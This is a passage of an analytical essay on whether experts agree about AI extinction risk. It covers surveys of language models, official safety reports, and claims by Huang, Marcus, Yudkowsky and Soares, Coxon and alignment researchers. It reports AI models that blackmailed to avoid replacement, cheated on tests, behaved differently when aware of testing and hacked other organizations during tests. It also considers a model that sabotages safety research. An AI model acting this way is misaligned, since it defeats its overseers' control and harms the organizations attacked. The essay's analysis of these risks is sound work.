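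Saeri and colleagues recruited technical, policy and risk specialists, rather than a single profession, and let them decide which risks they could judge. That suits a study of 24 different dangers. For the single question of extinction, it would be more informative to ask each kind of expert about the part they know and publish the answers separately, just as a panel divided over a laboratory leak should publish both of its estimates.

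### Agreement among language models

AI systems have so far come closest to agreeing on the risk of extinction. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, five times at each available reasoning setting. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. AI researchers' answers in 2023 had varied five times as much. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers.

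If these were 241 independent experts, the margin of error on their average would be only about 0.6 percentage points. But language models are trained on overlapping collections of text, which may well include the surveys and news coverage of them. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18 per cent of their explanations. Kauk therefore thinks that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and that AI systems may give people the impression that humans agree when they do not. By the formula for correlated experts, if the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, all 241 would be equivalent to about two independent experts.

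Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7 per cent for a typical cheap model to 13.2 per cent for one of the most expensive. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones. This could mean that better models understand their own abilities better, or only that newer models share more training data and go through similar training afterwards. Kauk suggests withholding the published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes.

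Human experts can have the same problem. A researcher who has read that colleagues put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent may give a similar number in the next survey without thinking much about it, and AI Impacts would count that answer as another opinion.

### What official reports treat as agreed

One of the most famous statements of agreement is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), a one-sentence appeal to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a worldwide priority, like nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. Their signatures are good evidence that concern is not confined to outsiders, but they do not show how likely the signatories think extinction is, because the statement gives no probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 per cent and someone who thinks it is 50 per cent could both sign it honestly.

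The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors and the support of 30 countries. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, stresses that the report's main purpose is to gather evidence. It can show where experts already agree, but it is not meant to bring them to agreement. Its writers may use research that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it good enough, which lets them keep up with a fast-moving field but makes the result depend more on their judgement.

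The second edition came out in February 2026. It treats it as established that AI systems have improved quickly but unevenly, that people already use them for fraud, fake images and cyberattacks, and that current safety measures have important gaps. It also says that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The report therefore supports the claim that AI causes some real harms now, but not the claim that catastrophe is near certain or the claim that it is impossible.

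A report like this can also go out of date quickly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company's systems during a test without the researchers running it knowing, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. Incidents like this change the evidence to be weighed in the next edition, though they do not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Their task is to summarize the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The United States opposed their appointment in February 2026. Bommasani, who wrote the proposal before the panel existed, added a note that its exact function was still unclear and that American opposition might weaken it. Like the IPCC, the panel could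 tell governments which claims have strong support, but it would lack the backing of one of the two countries that lead AI development.

A third group of experts, the panel of Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, published a report in 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions. The panel names cybersecurity as a major area of risk and says that dangers once regarded as science fiction are now emerging, but none of the 12 conclusions includes a probability of catastrophe. The panel also says that even five years ago, few people predicted where AI would be today. That is a good reason to be cautious about any forecast, including a reassuring one.

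### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani says scientists can help policymakers by producing evidence, summarizing it and forming a consensus about what it shows. Many people produce evidence for AI policy and a few summarize it, but he argues that nobody forms a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI research conference, to take on that job. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025.

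He gives two reasons for choosing a conference. A consensus has to be legitimate, so real experts must be able to take part easily, and NeurIPS already brings them together. It also has to be credible to outsiders, and NeurIPS has a strong reputation. The international summits on AI are less suitable because they depend on politics. At the first one, in 2023, the American vice-president called for attention to the full range of AI risks. Her successor said at the Paris summit in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

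Bommasani takes the IPCC as his model, including its working groups, repeated discussions and fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying they don't need to agree on everything. A conference could start with a narrow technical question, such as whether a particular safety test measures what it is meant to measure.

The proposal would be useful, but it has two weaknesses for questions about catastrophe. Most people at NeurIPS are experts on machine learning, so their agreement would be weak evidence of how governments would respond to a dangerous system. Many also work for AI companies or depend on their funding. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage these conflicts of interest as it does in peer review, but a reviewer can step aside from one paper, whereas the whole industry has an interest in AI policy.

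He also warns that parallel efforts could fragment the field instead of producing a shared view. Oppenheimer and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the IPCC and suggested that competing teams assess particular dangers. Their approach seems better here, because if a conference, a UN panel and a group of forecasters reached the same conclusion separately, that would be stronger evidence than one large process whose members had talked until they agreed.

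### Whether to use the probabilities at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to justify such a number:

- **From past cases.** An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys. No comparable set of cases exists for AI causing human extinction.
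- **From theory.** Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics. Nobody has a theory of AI and society that works like this.
- **From judgement.** Forecasters can give a personal estimate, but their past success with ordinary events does not show that they can estimate the chance of an unprecedented one.

The third point applies especially to small probabilities, where a good record proves as little as a clean run of safety tests. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will happen. A forecaster who exaggerated every risk a hundredfold could easily have the same record, and one who understated the risks might also go undetected.

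Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Their argument is a good reason not to base an expensive policy on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. It doesn't support the claim that the risk is zero, which is also a probability estimate and has no better foundation. It is also compatible with precautions that are worth their cost over a wide range of estimates, such as the filter in the town with Q in its water.

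Cotra (2026) is very worried about AI, but in *Science and speculation* she accepts a surprising amount of this argument. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence, such as rumours about the defendant, because strict rules protect against bias. Scientists' standards are similarly strict, so they are slow to accept a claim. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, but Cotra reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. She still thinks that relaxing governments' demand for scientific evidence would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation.

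She worries that AI leaves no time for this, because by the time researchers have a solid result about one generation of systems, people may be using the next. METR, where she works, ran a randomized trial which suggested that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid being assigned to do their usual tasks without AI.

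Cotra still sees a chance of a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. People now openly do all three. Researchers have also collected thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. She suggests that because AI keeps changing quickly, agreement about its risks could form much faster than it did for tobacco or climate change.

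The examples only partly support her. Those debates ended because people could observe what developers had done. The remaining dispute is largely about systems that nobody has built, and the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration didn't expect any test before 2030 to change their minds much. Faster research would help most with narrower questions, such as whether a given system can copy itself or hide its intentions from its testers. If AI systems do much of that research, scientists will also need to check whether the systems make the same mistakes.

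## Declarations that AI risk is settled, and how they hold up

In 2026 some prominent people said publicly that AI had no chance of ending the world soon. Others said that it would kill everyone if companies kept developing it, and a few researchers thought that the main technical problem was close to solved. The exact wording and date of each statement matter, because a claim about one year can easily become a claim about all time as people repeat it.

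### Huang's "0% chance"

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. In a CBS News interview in September 2026, he said of 2030, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

He has also made broader claims. In July he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", according to Hong's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (2026). In the CBS interview he called the idea that humanity would be gone in a decade "completely false", as Whiteside notes in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*. On 22 October he told reporters in Berlin, without limiting the claim to any period, that AI would not end human civilisation, according to Newsbeast's Greek-language report *Δεν είναι αλήθεια ότι η AI θα είναι το τέλος του ανθρώπινου* (2026).

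The size of the risk depends heavily on the date chosen. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Suppose it is exactly 10 per cent. If the danger is the same every year, the chance of extinction by September 2030 is about 4 per cent. If the danger rises steadily, so that the tenth year is ten times as dangerous as the first, the chance by then is about 2 per cent. Huang could therefore be nearly right about 2030 and still be badly wrong about 2036. Newspapers have also confused the dates, but in a way that exaggerates the near-term risk. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) presented an Anthropic researcher's ten-year estimate as a forecast for 2030.

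Huang's best argument is that the alarming estimates of AI risk have no scientific basis. In September the podcast host Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning computer scientist who had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang replied, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Hinton had made a similar point in August, when he told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess" because there is too little evidence to calculate a probability.

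This is a good objection to anyone who presents 10 per cent as a measurement, but it also applies to zero, which leaves no room for error. In the earlier example of a safety report whose argument might be unsound, allowing for a mistake raised the chance of disaster to one in a million. If AI had that chance of killing all eight billion people by 2030, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. Huang probably meant only that the chance was too small to worry about, which is more reasonable, but he would still need to show it.

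He also told Klein that the track record of people who predict doom is "horrible". This counts against anyone who named a date that has passed. But most of the warnings concern systems more capable than any that exist, so they have not yet been tested. A record of extinction predictions can also contain only failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

Huang's third argument treats safety as ordinary engineering. He compares AI with cars, which became safer as they developed. In October he said that AI was "completely in our control" and that better containment and monitoring of AI agents would have prevented the security incidents so far, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. According to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models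 had hacked into other organizations during tests, though some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails. If Huang is right about containment, companies could control these systems, but that does not show that they currently do. Cars also became safer partly because investigators could study the crashes, which is possible only if an accident leaves people alive to investigate it.

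Huang has a financial interest. He owns about 3.6 per cent of Nvidia, and the company has put billions of dollars into AI startups that buy its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). When Wall Street critics called these investments circular, he answered that Nvidia was financing genuine demand. He has also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI risk, telling CBS that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know what those reasons were.

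Huang also has a commercial interest in taking AI risk seriously. Hong points out that more spending on security would also sell chips, and in late September Nvidia released software to keep AI agents from exceeding their authority. He calls safety "paramount" and accepts that concerns about it are legitimate. If he had said that current systems cannot end the world and that he expected none to be able to by 2030, he would have had fairly good support. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Veiga summarizes it, found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

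### Marcus's more limited case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejected the same date for different reasons. On 10 September 2026, after Anderson Cooper interviewed a former Anthropic researcher on television, Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*.

Marcus thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, will probably exist eventually. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over now, or will be soon. His main point is that even if they were, anyone predicting extinction would still have to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person, and he says he has never seen anyone do this with any sophistication. He thinks the people who warn of extinction know little about how wars work. He argues that AI developers understand their own technology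 but have no special knowledge of how the rest of the world behaves.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. All three would require human action, and anyone attempting one would have to overcome significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, says forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Yet the RAND paper said that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". The columnist went further than the study and told readers that AI was not poised to extinguish humankind.

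Marcus's reassurance covers much less than Huang's. On 5 October he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost human lives and that the companies' self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). A reader who saw only the headline of his September essay could easily have thought he agreed with Huang. He still gives no probability, so it is hard to tell whether he considers extinction by 2030 impossible or only very unlikely.

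### The claim that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. The claim has no date, so they could agree with Huang about 2030 if they thought nobody would build one by then.

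Their argument runs roughly as follows. Companies train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals directly, and nobody can yet read those goals from the numbers. Because training rewards success, the system will come to pursue something, but probably not quite what its developers wanted. A superintelligence with other aims would have both the reason and the ability to take the resources people live on and to stop people from interfering. Engineers usually learn from failure, but they could not learn from this one because it would kill everyone.

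Each step is plausible, and some have good support, but near-certainty about the conclusion requires near-certainty about all of them. If the argument has four steps and each is 99 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion is 96 per cent likely. If each is 90 per cent likely, the conclusion is 66 per cent likely. That would still be a terrible risk, and enough to justify very expensive precautions, but it is much less certain than "everyone dies" implies.

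Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of multiplication because people who split a prediction into steps tend to forget that there may be several routes to the same outcome, so they can make almost anything look unlikely. He also denies that he needs to describe the route, since you can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. This is the best answer to Marcus and RAND, who want the route described. But we know that chess programs beat people because they have done it many times under fixed rules. We have no such record of a superintelligence fighting a war, and intelligence may help less when a plan depends on factories, supplies and luck.

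Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the objection that experts disagree, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the book's website. They argue that this much disagreement about how a machine works is a sign of an immature field. Immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies, they say, can make systems more powerful without understanding how they work. If physicists could somehow grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about the basic principles, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, their disagreement would not be comforting.

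In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat disagreement among experts as a sign that the field is immature. This is a good reply to anyone who says the disagreement means there is nothing to worry about, but it doesn't support the book's own claim. If the field is too immature to show that superintelligence would be safe, it is probably also too immature to show that it would kill everyone. They acknowledge that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

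Some of their comparisons are weaker. They write that roughly 100 of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have said that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe, but that is about the effects of using a weapon as intended. The closer parallel is Rudner's question of whether the first test would set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. They also note that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are outspoken about the danger of AI, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them for the work behind modern AI, dismisses it. Three people are too few to show how a field is divided.

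The same page puts Hinton's "independent personal assessment" above 50 per cent, although he usually gives the public a figure of 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton says he lowers his own figure to allow for colleagues who worry less. The engineers who averaged their estimates for the dam did the same thing. Anyone who combines Hinton's public figure with those colleagues' figures therefore counts the colleagues twice.

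### Coxon's claim about what developers believe

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

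This is a claim about what developers believe, though many people quoted it as a prediction of extinction. It would be true even if developers held this belief and were all mistaken, so neither the RAND study nor any argument about how wars work has any bearing on it.

Several of them confirmed part of it within days. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent within the next decade. "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," he wrote (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also said the risk from present models was low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, according to Common Dreams. Marcus thinks they are wrong about the danger but accepts that Coxon was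 in a position to report a view that was common, though presumably not universal, at the two companies.

Coxon's sentence is vaguer than it sounds, because "could" fits a 1 per cent chance as well as a 50 per cent one, and "the people building AI" might mean nearly all of them or a worried minority. Hubinger's ten-year period also runs to 2036, well past the end of the decade, and Veiga reports that Coxon's own estimate was 10 per cent over the same period. The replies therefore support a weaker claim, that some senior researchers put the chance at about 10 per cent or more by the mid-2030s.

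The replies do not show how many researchers fear extinction, because people chose whether to reply. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers say publicly that they fear it. There could be 200 who fear it, of whom one in ten spoke up, or 900, of whom only one in 45 did. An anonymous survey of the companies' staff could settle this within weeks. It would also fill a gap in the AI Impacts surveys, which probably reach too few of them.

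Coxon also wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". The strongest apparent evidence for that claim, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, is weaker than it looks. The Los Angeles Times says Reuters and the Financial Times reported in late September that the prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies have to tell investors in a prospectus what might go wrong, so it is an unlikely place for hype. But they also list remote dangers there to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely anyone at Anthropic thinks extinction is.

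### Whether alignment is nearly solved

Hardly anyone with authority has declared alignment solved, but a few researchers have come close. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes both cases and argues against the conclusion.

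The optimists have real evidence. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values, since the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a good grasp of words like "harmful". Companies have also improved their models in small steps. Garriga-Alonso argues from this that no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

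Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave the most detailed version of the evidence in January 2026. His title, *Alignment is not solved*, is blunt, but the subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable. His main measure is an automated audit:

1. A researcher gives one AI model, the auditor, a situation to explore, such as a plan to shut the tested model down unless it harms people.
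2. The auditor talks to the tested model and tries to make it misbehave.
3. A third model reads the conversation and scores how badly the tested model behaved.

By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about models that cheated on programming tests, lied, or used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Fairly simple additions to the training reduced the rate of blackmail in Anthropic's tests to almost zero, where it stayed.

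The audit could mislead if models behave well only when they notice a test. Leike's team found a set of training data that had made one model much better at noticing tests, and removed it. The model then noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike concluded that awareness of tests had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall progress, and said he could not speak for other companies' models. Eight months later, Coxon gave a more worrying account, telling Axios that models knowing when people are testing them was "just a daily fact" of the work, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Both accounts could be true, since a model could often notice a test without changing what it does.

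All of this is evidence about models that people can still check. Leike says researchers are working "on easy mode", because they can read a model's output and tell whether it is any good. Once models do things that nobody understands, many current methods will no longer work the same way. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved. He hopes nobody will have to solve it directly. People would only need to build a model as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that model would work out the rest.

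Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned and that this plan might work. But he expects alignment to get much harder, because people will use each generation of models to help build the next. A misaligned model could quietly sabotage safety research so that its successor shared its aims instead of ours, and leave taking over the world to that successor.

The risk of failure grows with the number of generations. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing good aims on to the next, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten generations is about 90 per cent. At 95 per cent per generation, it is only about 60 per cent. Garriga-Alonso would reply that this calculation is too gloomy, because people can spot a bad generation and retrain it. That is true if the failure is visible. So the disagreement depends largely on whether a misaligned model could hide what it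 was doing. Today's models provide little evidence on this, because researchers mostly know about the misbehaviour they have caught.

A reader who commented on Leike's essay objected that if copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most alignment research, they may all make the same mistake, and the models checking the work may miss it too. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Leike also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and alignment research is such a task.

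In the incidents of July 2026, after Leike's essay, newer Anthropic models hacked into three organizations, although earlier ones had done almost perfectly on tests for blackmail and similar behaviour. This suggests that a good score on tests for one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence about another kind, even in models of about the same ability. The tests could still be useful, because hacking during a badly set-up exercise is a different kind of failure from those they measured.

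According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start breaking down once models were far beyond human ability. Even Dalrymple's lower figure of 5 per cent is a one in 20 chance of human extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks aligned AI is possible, but companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match what people accept from nuclear reactors. That standard is much stricter than the one Garriga-Alonso seems to have in mind when he calls current strategies enough.

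### The declarations against the five conditions

Coxon's claim is not in this table, because it is about opinion. The judgements rest on what each person had said in public by late 2026:

| Declaration | Precise claim | Independent support | Dissent answered | Argument unlikely to fail | Trigger for reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance that the world ends in 2030 (Huang) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
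| AI ending humanity is "complete nonsense" (Huang) | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI will not kill everyone by 2030 (Marcus) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Cannot tell | No |
| Superintelligence built by present methods kills everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Current strategies are enough for alignment (Garriga-Alonso) | No | No | Partly | No | No |

Huang's statement about 2030 gets "partly" for independent support because many people who fear AI also doubt that it will kill everyone so soon, but few of them would put the chance at zero. Yudkowsky and Soares do better than Huang on answering dissent, since they published replies to a long list of objections. Their claim is only partly precise because it is unclear how much a method would have to differ from present ones to fall outside it. The limit to present methods also gives them a partial trigger, since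 a real science of how AI systems form goals would reopen the question.

None of the five claims can yet be called settled. Replacing "0%" with "very unlikely" would fix most of what is wrong with Huang's first claim. His second would need a date, a definition of the harm and an answer to the people who have studied it. Yudkowsky and Soares could drop the certainty and keep nearly all of their case for precautions, but their book's title would no longer match their claim.

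### How each side treats its dissenters

Coxon's critics attacked his character as well as his argument. Marcus describes false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and a claim that he was an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thinks most of the attackers were on the political right, but he names none of them. His account is useful because he disagrees with Coxon about the danger, but it shows little about how many people joined in or whether anyone organized them.

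Money is the easiest motive to check. Coxon told Mills that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a high valuation of the company. He still has shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he worried about what competition would lead to later. He probably would have left that out if he were trying to damage his former employer.

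Other critics suspect the industry as a whole. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx argues that the warnings serve the companies' finances. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, more carefully sets aside what the executives really believe and says talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already causes. She also mentions that AI shares fell during that month's warnings. This doesn't fit well with the theory that fear attracts money, though a fall over two weeks is weak evidence about the long run. Marcus thinks every such warning brings in billions more from investors. Nobody has shown that the warnings caused the investment, and both could have grown because the systems became more capable.

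Huang's version of the charge is partly about consistency. He says that people who really believed AI would end civilisation ought to stop working on it. Coxon did stop, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. Those who stay usually answer that a less careful competitor would take their place. That may be an excuse, but a sincere person might also think it, so staying at a company is poor evidence that someone is lying.

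Sceptics face suspicion too. In October, Hinton told CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced and suggested that Nvidia had a commercial interest in rapid AI development, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). That interest is documented, but the claim that it shapes Huang's opinion is an allegation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some eminent scientists dismiss the concerns with little counterargument. That is unfair to critics like Marcus, who reviewed their book in detail and objected to particular steps in its argument.

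Some of the people who have ridiculed warnings about AI have more power than others. In September President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and Marcus recalls that the New York Times Book Review compared the book by Yudkowsky and Soares to Scientology. A bad review is part of ordinary debate, but a president who calls a warning a hoax may also affect which research officials are willing to fund. That possibility is a reason for concern, though it doesn't show that funding decisions have been affected.

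The best-documented pressure on dissenters in AI came from contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

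OpenAI has confirmed that the terms existed and that it withdrew them. How much Altman knew is still disputed. Nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of the agreements, or what they would have said. Some may have wanted to warn about safety, and others to complain about pay or managers. Until May 2024, anyone judging opinion inside OpenAI by former staff's public statements was therefore missing an unknown number of critics.
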